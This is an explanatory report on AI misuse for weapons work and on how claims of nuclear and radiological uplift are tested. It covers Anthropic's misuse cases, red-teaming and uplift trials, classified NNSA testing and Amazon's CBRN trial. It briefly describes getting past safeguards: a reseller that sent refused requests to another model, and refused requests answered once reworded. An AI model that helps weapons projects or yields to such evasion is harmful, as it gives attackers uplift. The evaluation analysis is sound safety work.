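Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and other companies. It has also introduced new classifiers (programs that label conversations) to detect and block work on powerful explosives and other weapons. But the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so the ban didn't stop the cell from using it.

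The case fits the claim that AI helps people who already have resources. Anthropic writes that the actors in its weapons-development cases already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. Its report does not name the Yemeni group. The Houthi movement, which controls much of northern Yemen, makes many of its weapons inside the country from smuggled and imported parts, according to the research program XCEPT. The Jerusalem Post reported that investigators thought the movement still depended on outside suppliers for advanced missiles and drones but had some technical expertise of its own. If the cell belonged to the Houthis, it was well placed to use AI's help with programming.

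In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the Yemen case and draws a nearly opposite lesson, that "AI systems democratize expertise and capability". The two readings are compatible if AI lets a small team do work that used to take a much larger engineering staff but doesn't help a person who has no rocket. Another of Anthropic's cases fits this explanation. A group in Russia, which the company believes was a small team of freelancers and not a state body, used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. The group had far fewer resources than a defense ministry, but its members were specialists with equipment.

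Neither case shows how much difference AI made. The Yemeni cell's one known field test went badly, but Claude may still have saved the cell a year of work. The report gives no way to tell, and nobody knows how far the cell would have got with hired programmers, another company's model or more time. Anthropic's own investigation is the only source for most of the story.

The case bears mainly on delivery, the last of the five stages in Bajema and Zarka's study. Missiles usually carry conventional warheads, and the report does not connect the cell with any nuclear project. Guidance software is also close to the ideal task for a language model, which can write code, run it in a simulation and correct it without touching any hardware, whereas fissile material cannot be obtained through software alone.

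### What the record of misuse can show

There is no publicly documented case of anyone using an AI model to pursue a nuclear or radiological weapon, to steal nuclear material or to sabotage a nuclear facility. Anthropic's report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 covers seven areas, including biology, hacking and conventional weapons, but none is nuclear or radiological. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, October 2026) treats the first major terrorist attack aided by AI as still to come. Its nine predictions concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

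Some violent people are interested in using AI, so a general lack of interest does not explain this. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that followers of extremist groups regularly ask how AI could help them plan attacks. It also describes a study suggesting that about a third of chatbots might help.

The lack of a public nuclear case is some evidence against a large number of attempts, but very little against the handful that most people in nuclear security worry about. Suppose that five groups had sought serious nuclear help from AI, and that each had a 30 percent chance of using a closely monitored service. Suppose also that the company would notice half of those who did, and that half of the cases it noticed would become public. These figures are all guesses, but under them each group would have a 7.5 percent chance of appearing in the public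 record, and the chance that none of the five appeared would be about 68 percent (0.925 to the fifth power). With twenty groups, that chance would fall to about 21 percent.

The guess about publication may well be too high. Governments classify much of what they know about nuclear threats, and companies have reasons not to disclose a case that could point others toward something dangerous. Even when Anthropic published its biological cases, it withheld the countries, institutions and biological agents.

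A company's monitoring can also miss work done outside its own service. One of the China-based actors in Anthropic's weapons cases ran a model on its own internal network alongside Claude, and Anthropic could observe only the work that went through Claude. In one of the biological cases, a service that resold access to Claude passed sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately might not appear in any company's records. Reports like Anthropic's therefore show that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not how common misuse is, even on Claude, because the company picked its most notable and novel cases.

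That selection also affects the comparison between groups and lone attackers. The Yemeni cell worked on its missiles over many sessions, which gave investigators plenty to notice, while a lone attacker may ask a few questions and stop. The man who blew up the Cybertruck in Las Vegas consulted ChatGPT about explosives five days beforehand, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), and OpenAI gave the police his chat logs only after the attack. If that is typical, reports of disrupted misuse will overrepresent organized projects, and AI will seem to favor groups more than it does. There may also be some bias in the other direction, because inexperienced people tend to be worse at hiding what they want. Anthropic observes in its section on biology that openly stated bad intentions often indicate an unsophisticated user.

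## How can a claim that a model gives nuclear help be tested?

There is no public case of nuclear misuse to study, so claims about what a model could do for an attacker have to rest on tests. The five common kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest, are a single alarming answer, a knowledge test, probing by experts, a trial that compares people with and without the model, and testing by people who know nuclear secrets. Each kind shows something different, and readers can easily mistake a result from one for a result from another.

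### Alarming answers and refusals

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to build a nuclear weapon, gets a detailed and confident reply, and publishes it. If the exchange is genuine, the developer's safeguards failed that time. But this does not establish that the chatbot made building a weapon any easier, and the reply may be wrong. The typical error is to mistake fluency for accuracy. Experts who examined GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2023, to see whether it could help with nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, found that its inaccurate answers often looked persuasive. Few journalists could find the mistakes in a reply about weapons physics, and perhaps few physicists could either.

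A refusal is equally poor evidence that a model is harmless. Training a model to decline requests changes how it responds but does not erase what it learned earlier, so a request that was refused may get an answer when worded differently. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a set of ordinary exams, its average score was 73.7 percent before training with human feedback and 74.0 percent after. None of the exams covered weapons, but there is no obvious reason why knowledge of nuclear engineering would disappear when knowledge of chemistry and law did not.

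Evaluators who want to measure capability therefore test a version without refusal training. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report on a model released that December, calls this the "pre-mitigation" version and says that OpenAI uses it only for worst-case testing. In one biology test that compared o1 with human experts, OpenAI could not give overall results for the released versions because they consistently refused at some stages. Counting these refusals as wrong answers would have greatly understated the model's knowledge.

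Tests of the released version are still useful because they show what an ordinary customer would get. But they measure the safeguards, which matter less for an open-weight model.

### Knowledge tests

In a knowledge test, evaluators ask the model a fixed set of questions and count the correct answers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry test of 600 questions, which Scale AI developed with a US government testing center and tried on about 30 frontier models. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67 percent correctly.

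OpenAI gave o1 two such tests on nuclear subjects, both written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to the spread of nuclear weapons. The released version of o1 beat GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, by 20 percent on this test. The other had 87 harder questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, calculation, and connections between fields, and o1 scored 70 percent on it.

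The 70 percent score is hard to interpret. OpenAI reported human experts' scores for several of its biology tests but not for the nuclear ones, so a reader cannot tell whether a good graduate student would have scored 40 or 90 percent. Guessing also inflates the score. If each question had four options, a model that knew 60 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 70 percent. There were only 87 questions, and if they were a random sample of everything an evaluator might have asked, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way.

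A high score shows that the model has knowledge somebody might need, but not that the person lacked that knowledge or could use it. Multiple-choice questions are especially poor at testing tacit knowledge, because picking the right option from a list is much easier than working out what went wrong in a workshop. A low score is more informative, provided that the evaluators got the model to perform at its best, since a model that fails textbook questions is unlikely to guide anybody through a difficult project.

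The test questions may also have been in the model's training data. OpenAI found that 39 percent of the questions in the law school admission test it gave GPT-4 had appeared in the model's training data, although GPT-4 did no worse on the others. Scale keeps its chemistry questions private to keep them out of training data. Scale's research lead described the project as partly a study of how much uplift a beginner can get, but no beginners take part in the test, so it can measure that only indirectly.

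### Red-teaming by experts

In *red-teaming*, experts test a model by trying to get harmful help from it. They can ask follow-up questions, challenge vague replies, and pursue promising answers, as a real user might. A positive result is more convincing than a high exam score, because a knowledgeable person has judged the help accurate and relevant. A negative result shows that these experts found no serious help in the time they had.

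The GPT-4 testers of 2023 put the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines. Using GPT-4 shortened research time, in some cases by several hours and without a loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information, and that this would most help people without scientific training. The testers also found that answers were often too vague or impractical to use, that longer answers had more mistakes, and that the model repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. Requests for multi-step instructions for a radiological device were among those more likely to get vague or inaccurate answers.

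Those results include a comparison with search, which later red-teaming has often lacked. But OpenAI reported the four weapon types largely together and did not publish how many questions the testers asked, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the time saved came from nuclear questions. Saving an expert several hours of reading is also modest help for a project that would take years and depend on stolen material.

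The work on o1 was more structured. OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects, with experience in industry and government. They learned the company's four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and took a 20-question quiz to confirm they understood them. They then held 42 conversations with the version of o1 that had no refusal training. The final ratings were Low for 32 conversations and Medium for 10. Individual experts had first rated four of the 42 High, but other experts later lowered those ratings to Low or Medium.

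This procedure makes the result look more reassuring than it is, because only conversations first rated High or above went to further reviewers. That was a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it meant that reviewers could correct a rating that was too high, while a dangerous conversation wrongly rated Low was never checked again.

OpenAI designated o1 as Low risk overall for creating radiological and nuclear weapons, even though almost a quarter of the conversations had ended with a rating of Medium. That designation applied to the released version, which had refused all the prompts that experts rated Medium or High. It therefore described the model together with its safeguards, although the heading referred to capability.

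Forty-two conversations are also too few to reliably detect serious help if it is rare. If, for illustration, the model gave such help in one conversation out of fifty, there would be about a 43 percent chance (0.98 to the 42nd power) of seeing none in 42. Good experts should find such help sooner than random questions would, but they may not ask what a confused beginner would ask.

The typical error in red-teaming is to stop when the model produces something worrying. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that testers seldom find out whether a person could use the text, or what a motivated person could have done with a search engine instead. An expert who judges that an answer would help a beginner is making a prediction, which can be tested in a trial with beginners.

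### Uplift trials

An *uplift trial* compares people who have the model with people who have only the baseline tools. Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in skill and motivation, and then give everyone the same task. The result is a subtraction:

uplift = average result with the model − average result with the baseline

If people with the model clearly do better than people without it, that is evidence that the model caused the improvement. Alarming answers from the model can't establish this, however many there are. The result still depends on who took part, what the comparison group could use, and what counted as success. Changing any of these can turn a worrying finding into a reassuring one.

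In a hypothetical test, twenty beginners write plans for repairing an old church clock, and clockmakers mark them out of 100. The ten beginners with a search engine score 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 75 and 85. The ten with a language model score 55, 60, 60, 65, 65, 65, 70, 70, 75 and 75.

| Measure of success | Search engine | Language model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 46 | 66 | 20 points |
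| Pass mark of 50 | 4 of 10 pass | 10 of 10 pass | 6 more pass |
| Pass mark of 70 | 2 of 10 pass | 4 of 10 pass | 2 more pass |
| Pass mark of 80 | 1 of 10 passes | None pass | 1 fewer passes |

The model helped the weakest people a great deal, but the one excellent plan came from someone who read widely. With a pass mark of 50, the model looks transformative. With a pass mark of 80, it looks slightly harmful, though that difference comes from a single person. The right pass mark is the score above which the clock would run. Somebody can find that score by building the clocks, but nobody can do the same for nuclear weapons, so the pass mark there is partly an expert's opinion.

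The baseline matters just as much. If people average 62 with an older free model and 15 with no tools, the new model's uplift is only four points over the first baseline but 51 over the second. Researchers use "uplift" in these different ways. FedScoop defines it as help beyond a person's existing knowledge, which will usually give a larger number than a comparison with internet search. As with the bicycle mechanic, a trial of professional clockmakers alone might find almost no uplift.

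Two biology studies show how the measure of success can change the result. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares them. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. (If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 34 percent of the model group.) In the other, 153 people did practical laboratory work, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed the full series of steps. The studies tested different things, so both results may be right. For nuclear weapons, researchers can run something like the written study, as Amazon has done with nuclear scenarios, but they could hardly run the practical one.

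The main weakness of nuclear trials is that participants can't be tested on the real task. They have to work on a substitute, such as a written plan or a harmless task that needs similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers first check whether scores on a substitute predict scores on other, similar tasks. As an example of a minimum standard, they suggest that the substitute explain a quarter of the variation in scores on the other task. This is better than no check, but it leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, and researchers still can't check whether the substitute predicts performance on the real task.

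They also recommend a third group in which the model works alone. If the model alone scores as well as people using it, the people are only passing on its answers. They prefer to express uplift as a ratio, the result with the model divided by the result without it. A ratio is useful when success is rare. A rise from 1 percent to 5 percent is only four percentage points, but it means five times as many people succeed. However, the ratio becomes unreliable when the result without the model is close to zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, where somebody succeeds with the model and nobody does without it, as a sign of a new capability that calls for the highest scrutiny. Yet if twenty people are split evenly between the two groups and only one succeeds, that person will be in the model group half the time by chance alone, and the ratio will be infinite.

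Small trials are also likely to miss real effects. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, which they suggest might be a fivefold increase. By a standard formula, detecting a fivefold rise in the success rate from 5 percent to 25 percent would take about 80 people in each group, while a fivefold rise from 1 percent to 5 percent would take about 470. Few organizations can find 940 suitable people for a nuclear exercise. The typical error is therefore to report "no significant difference" from a small trial as if it meant no uplift. A developer who wants to claim safety should meet the harder standard of showing that the data rule out an effect large enough to worry about.

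An average can also mislead, because attackers are not average participants. They may have months instead of an afternoon, and a trial could find little average benefit even if a few skilled, persistent people gained a lot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows a framework from older experimental sciences that separates four questions: whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, whether the model caused it, whether the task measures the ability in question, and whether the result carries over to other people and settings. Random assignment mainly helps with the question of cause, and the last two questions are the hardest to answer in nuclear trials.

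There is no settled standard yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its first draft guidance on the subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on November 24, 2026, and is taking comments until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

### The secrecy problem

All the tests so far require someone to judge whether an answer is right. In most fields, an evaluator can hire a specialist and publish the marking scheme. For nuclear weapons, many of the people best able to judge answers have had access to classified information and are not allowed to say publicly what is wrong with an answer, because a correction would reveal something. Even saying that an answer is correct could confirm a guess. Specialists without that access can speak freely, but they may not know whether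 an answer that agrees with the public literature would work.

A company can read every output of its model and still not know which ones are sensitive. OpenAI used no classified information in testing o1 and acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. It thought a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. With that reservation, OpenAI concluded that the released o1 could not meaningfully help with a nuclear or radiological weapon. People who quote the rating tend to omit the reservation.

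Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, doubts that tests would find much. Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so one trained without nuclear secrets cannot reveal any. This is a good reason not to expect a chatbot to recite classified documents, but a less convincing reason not to test, since the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also started without secrets and still produced a credible design.

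Under the US Atomic Energy Act, some information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, even if someone worked it out independently. This principle is known as "born secret". Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* discusses what it could mean for AI and describes the Princeton undergraduate's bomb paper, which drew only on public information. A model could in principle produce something similar, and the company running it might not recognize the result.

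### Testing with classified knowledge

People with the necessary clearance can test the model in private. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US nuclear weapons, began doing this with Anthropic's Claude in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA staff tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

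Testers with security clearance could recognize an accurate answer where outside experts would have to guess. They could also notice when a model combined harmless facts into something sensitive. A positive result would therefore be strong evidence that the model's knowledge is dangerous. It would not by itself show uplift, because the testers still wouldn't know how much more a beginner could do with the answer than without it. The most informative test would be an uplift trial graded by people with clearance, and nobody has publicly reported one for nuclear weapons.

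Axios reported that Anthropic withheld the findings of the pilot because of their sensitivity. Anthropic later wrote that NNSA staff had red-teamed its models for a year in a secure environment and that the work was continuing. NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that could be shared outside the classified system, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier for nuclear conversations. Neither organization has published how many people took part, what they asked, what they compared Claude with, or whether Claude gave them anything useful.

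NNSA's help in building a classifier is only weak evidence that it had found a problem, because a careful agency might want monitoring before any danger appeared. Anthropic's decision to keep selling the models is also weak evidence that any problem was not serious, because a company might decide that safeguards had dealt with what the testers found. If the government would keep quiet whatever it found, its silence is not evidence either way. The typical error with classified testing is to treat the fact that it took place as a favorable result.

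Other developers do not appear to have announced comparable nuclear testing by late 2026, though some may have had it without saying so. In October 2024, President Biden directed the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could work with NNSA in the same way, but the offer does not show that any of them did. Less-known developers would probably find such access hardest to get. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed agreements with the government's AI testing center, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, but those agreements do not by themselves provide access to NNSA's weapons specialists.

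The center, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading *unclassified* evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The named priorities include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, although the center is supposed to coordinate with the Department of Energy on evaluations. When the center and its British counterpart tested o1 in 2024, the outside experts NIST credits came from agencies concerned with hacking and biology.

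The center is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials said the center's leaders had been asked to report informally to the White House. The center had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on particular AI systems. The November draft on uplift shows that it still publishes guidance on methods, but readers may have to wait for its findings on a particular model.

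Classified testing is growing, though so far the growth has been in tests of hacking ability. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified government assessment of models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers that already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and that take no money from the developers. The same arrangement could work for nuclear testing. The public still wouldn't see the models' answers, but would know that someone other than the agency and the developer had checked them.

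### Questions to ask of a claim

CSIS recommends that evaluators state which harm they have in mind, who would cause it, what that person already has, which obstacle the model lowers and which obstacles remain. Few announcements about nuclear risk include all of this. A reader who meets one, whether alarming or reassuring, can ask:

1. Which harm is the claim about? Help with a dirty bomb is no evidence of help with a nuclear explosion.
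2. Who got the help, and what skills, equipment and material did they already have?
3. What was the baseline: no tools, a search engine, or another model that anyone can use?
4. Did the evaluators test the model with its refusals or without them, and could it use tools such as a web browser?
5. What counted as success, and did the evaluators choose the pass mark before they saw the results?
6. If they found no effect, how large an effect could they have missed?
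7. Who judged the answers, and did the judges know enough to recognize a wrong one?
8. Would anybody have published the result if it had gone the other way?

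## What did controlled trials with nuclear scenarios find?

Only one large public trial seems to have reported separate results for a nuclear scenario. In that trial, beginners who used a language model did not write clearly better nuclear plans than beginners who used a search engine, but the model did help with radiological plans. Amazon ran the trial with Nemesys Insights, an outside firm that assesses Amazon's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues reported the results in July 2026 in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*.

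The trial grew out of Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, in which the company promises not to release a model that crosses a *capability threshold*, a level of ability set in advance, without suitable safeguards. A model crosses the CBRN threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction gives "material uplift" beyond public tools and would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". Nearly all of these terms need definitions before anyone can test a model against the threshold, and much of the paper consists of those definitions.

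### Who took part and what they did

The organizers invited over 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and vetting and the exercise left 527 usable entries across the four weapon types. People in the nuclear part needed no background and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. Those in the radiological part needed at least one college-level course that dealt with radiation, but could not have finished a degree in the field.

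Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out anyone more skilled. The first is that Amazon's policy concerns people whom a model would newly enable, which is fair. The second is that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect. This looks mistaken, because both groups would have that ability, so it would cancel out when they are compared. Because the trial left out more skilled people, it provides no evidence about the small states and organized groups that might gain most from AI.

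Everyone wrote a plan for an imaginary attacker in a fixed scenario. What they could use depended on their group:

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) | People in the nuclear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | Search engine | Did not attend | 44 |
| Model from the start | Model | Did not attend | 46 |
| Search, then model | Search engine | Revised the plan with the model | 45 |

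This design measures two kinds of help separately. Gupta and colleagues call help in making a new plan *generative uplift*. They measured it by comparing the people who started with the model to everyone who spent the first day with a search engine (46 and 89 people, respectively, in the nuclear part). They call help in improving an existing plan *revisionist uplift*, and measured it by comparing the 45 revised plans with the same people's first attempts. The distinction is useful because someone with a poor plan may need criticism of it more than help writing a new one. In at least one of the four weapon types, the two comparisons gave statistically significant results in opposite directions.

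Participants knew the model only by a false name. They had 6,829 conversations with it, or about 19 for each plan they wrote or revised using it, so a lack of uplift can't be explained by people ignoring the model.

Two technical experts and two operational experts (people who had studied or worked against terrorism or organized crime) then graded each plan separately, without knowing whether it had involved the model. Another expert joined if their scores were far apart. The technical experts scored each part of a plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The operational experts judged whether the attacker could carry out the non-scientific work and avoid getting caught. Both groups also estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

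Before grading, facilitators removed remarks that showed a model had been used. But text written with a model's help often has a recognizable style, and Gupta and colleagues don't report checking whether graders could still tell which answers had such help. If they could, their expectations about AI may have raised or lowered the scores.

### The rule for deciding that help was material

A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter, both in making plans and in revising them. One measure that met this standard was enough for a finding of material uplift in that weapon type.

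The researchers set a significance threshold of 5 percent, meaning that a difference at least as large as the one they saw would turn up less than 5 percent of the time if the model had no effect. A study with many measures is likely to produce such a difference by chance, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. They also required the gain to be at least 10 percent of the scale, such as one point on a scale from 0 to 10 or ten percentage points on a probability estimate.

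Suppose that beginners plan a school vegetable garden, some with a search engine and some with a model, and gardeners score the plans on ten measures. With ten tests, the limit falls from 0.05 to 0.005. Three of the measures come out as follows, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large by luck alone:

| Measure | Gain in making a plan | Gain in revising a plan | Does it count? |
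|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 10) | 1.4 points, *p* = 0.001 | 1.2 points, *p* = 0.003 | Yes |
| Completeness (0 to 10) | 2.5 points, *p* = 0.0001 | 0.6 points, *p* = 0.001 | No, the gain in revising is under one point |
| Chance of a harvest (0 to 100%) | 14 points, *p* = 0.02 | 16 points, *p* = 0.001 | No, 0.02 is above the limit of 0.005 |

The accuracy scores are enough to establish material uplift. Without them, the verdict would be "no material uplift", even though the model made new plans much more complete. The rule is good at preventing false alarms, but it can give a negative verdict even when the model helped quite a lot.

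Three further criteria concerned only the plans made with the model. For the first, graders judged whether the model's instruction matched that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, and 10 percent of their ratings had to reach that level. (The paper is inconsistent about whether they rated plans or conversations.) For the second, whether the model gave practical scientific instruction, the researchers searched the conversations for words like "steps" and words like "gram", which also appear in ordinary instructions such as recipes. The third was whether a plan's estimated chance of success exceeded a threshold based on historical cases.

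### Results for the four weapon types

Only the radiological part met the rule for material uplift. Each estimated chance in the table is the lower of two averages, one from the technical experts and one from the operational experts, with the historical bar in brackets.

| Weapon type | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Chance of delivery | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
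| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (bar: 55%) | 11% (bar: 3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (bar: 26%) | 2.6% (bar: 4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (bar: 7%) | 21% (bar: 2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (bar: 17%) | Not part of the scenario |

The chemical and radiological results show why a trial needs a comparison group. Graders rated 69 percent of the model's instruction as expert-level in the chemical part and 68 percent in the radiological part, yet only one of the two showed material uplift. For the same reason, the 26 percent rated expert-level in the nuclear part is not evidence of uplift. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction should now be expected from such a model and does not distinguish a dangerous case from a harmless one.

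However, they did not consider the nuclear result entirely settled. In an appendix, they gave medium priority to finding out why the model helped users reach "expert-level plans in calibration test" in the nuclear part. The paper does not describe that test, so it is hard to judge how significant this is.

In the radiological part, the model helped mainly with the technical side of new plans. Technical experts gave plans written with the model from the start an average 28 percent chance of delivery, compared with 17 percent for plans first written with a search engine and then revised with the model. Perhaps people who had already committed to a poor idea used the model to polish it. The rule requires a measure that passed both in making plans and in revising them, but the written results do not identify which one did.

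The percentages are not credible as forecasts. Taken literally, the nuclear figure means that about one in twelve beginners could, after a few hours of planning, obtain fissile material and move it to a buyer or collaborator abroad. Known thefts don't support a rate anywhere near that high. The radiological figures are just as odd. Graders gave the average beginner's plan a 21 percent chance of causing 100 casualties (people exposed to dangerous radiation, not necessarily killed). In the data behind the historical bar, only 3 of 42 known radiological plots led to the use of any material, and none caused 100 casualties. Graders were instructed to assume that a real attacker would have weeks or months to fill in details, and so not to penalize brief notes, which may explain part of the gap.

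The percentages are more useful for comparing groups with each other than with the historical bars, which depend on how often past attackers succeeded. For chemical weapons, 11 percent falls far short of the bar, while 7 percent would be enough for radiological ones. The nuclear bar comes from 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of the most dangerous nuclear material. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of them, leaving four apparent successes, or 17 percent. These cases include only people who had already obtained the material, whereas a participant's plan also had to cover how to get it. The bar is therefore probably too high for a fair comparison, although counting thefts that nobody noticed would raise it. With only 23 cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 7 to 37 percent.

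### Amazon's response to the radiological finding

After the trial, Amazon added training examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated the filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Gupta and colleagues write that follow-up testing under the same framework "confirmed that the mitigated model no longer exceeded the pre-specified thresholds". They give no numbers for the retest and do not say how many people took part or whether it included all three groups.

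Those details matter because a borderline result will often fall below the threshold on a retest even if nothing has changed. Gupta and colleagues describe the original radiological result as only slightly above the threshold. A smaller retest would make a drop below it even more likely. The safeguards may have worked, and the changes were sensible either way, but the published account does not show how much they reduced the AI's help.

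The paper does not name the model, but it was probably Nova 2.0 Lite, which Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) had assessed in January in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. They too describe a large study by Nemesys that found radiological uplift and put the nuclear risk below the threshold. The two papers also share several authors. But the January paper reports nearly 800 participants, while the other reports 527 usable entries, and neither mentions the other's study. If it was the same trial, roughly a third of the participants may have dropped out or produced nothing usable. That could distort the comparison if, say, weaker planners gave up more often in one group than another.

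The January report is also difficult to reconcile with the July rules. According to Krishna and colleagues, Nemesys concluded that the model stayed below the "overall" CBRN threshold despite the radiological finding. Under the July rules, uplift is established when a model meets all the criteria, and the radiological part met all of them. Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", which includes a radiological weapon. So either "overall" means something like an average over the four types, which the threshold does not mention, or the model crossed the threshold and Amazon relied on safeguards. The policy allows a release with suitable safeguards, but that differs from concluding that the model stayed below the threshold.

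For the nuclear result, it matters more whether the model could refuse. Krishna and colleagues took the low chemical, biological and nuclear results as confirming that Amazon's existing safety systems were effective, which suggests the safeguards were on. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, present their results as a pre-release evaluation that does not characterize the deployed model. If the safeguards were on, the nuclear result may show only that the model declined to help. Amazon's policy calls for a test of maximum capability followed by a separate test of safeguards, so the company presumably knows which one this trial was.

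The timing of the trial is also unclear. Amazon wrote in its December 2025 technical report on the Nova 2 models that its assessments with Nemesys were continuing, but that the models were below the CBRN threshold in current evaluations. The radiological finding came out a month later. Without dates for the trial, outsiders cannot tell whether customers had access to the model before the extra safeguards were in place.

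### Weaknesses of the nuclear result

The nuclear scenario covered obtaining and moving fissile material, but not building a device. This was reasonable, because getting the material is the bottleneck and it would be unwise to ask hundreds of people to plan a bomb. But it means that the nuclear part of the trial did not test Amazon's own threshold, which refers to producing and deploying a weapon. It also did not cover sabotage of a nuclear facility. And because each participant was given a target and a scenario, the trial could not show whether AI helps people choose a target, which is where the experts who met in Vienna expected it to help most.

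One of the measures could hardly have detected a material gain. Technical experts gave nuclear plans made with the model an average 8 percent chance of delivery. A gain had to be at least ten percentage points to count as material, so the average without the model would have had to be minus 2 percent, which is impossible. Even an eightfold increase, from 1 percent to 8 percent, would not have counted. Vaccaro and colleagues' preference for ratios makes sense here. However, graders probably cannot confidently tell a 1 percent plan from an 8 percent plan, and other measures, such as accuracy and completeness, had room to rise.

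Those measures had a different problem, which was that the groups were small. Suppose the 5 percent limit had to cover 20 tests and scores on the 0-to-10 scales had a standard deviation of two points. By a standard formula, a model that truly raised a score by one point, the smallest gain that counts, would pass the comparison of new plans only about 40 percent of the time. It would also have to pass the comparison for revising. A model that helped on every measure would have several chances to pass, so the trial would probably have detected a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

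The comparison of revised plans has a flaw that works in the opposite direction. Nobody spent a second day revising with only a search engine, so any improvement that day could have come from the model, four more hours of work, or a night's sleep. This makes the positive radiological result less convincing and the negative nuclear result somewhat more convincing, since the nuclear plans did not improve enough to count as a positive result even with all three advantages.

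It is also unclear whether people with the model could search the web. Gupta and colleagues write that the group without the model "instead" had internet access, which suggests that the others did not. If so, the trial measured whether a model is better than a search engine, although a real attacker would use both. An earlier trial of Meta's Llama 3 models, reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), handled this better by giving all participants internet access and only some of them the model. Participants worked in pairs for six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. That trial found no significant uplift either, but it had no nuclear or radiological part.

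Nobody carried out any of the plans, which Gupta and colleagues consider the most basic limit of their study. Researchers can get closer to practice in biology, as the Los Alamos laboratory did in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. But such studies can take months to plan and run, and that pilot had only ten participants, five in each group.

Amazon tested its own product, and it chose the rule, the thresholds and what to publish. Seven of the eleven people who wrote the paper worked at Amazon during the project, and the other four are from Nemesys. Krishna and colleagues call Nemesys an independent auditor, but this overstates its independence because its staff write papers with the client. Gupta and colleagues say they set their criteria before collecting data, but they mention no public registration that would let others check. However, Amazon published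 an unwelcome radiological result that it could have withheld, which makes its reporting somewhat more credible.

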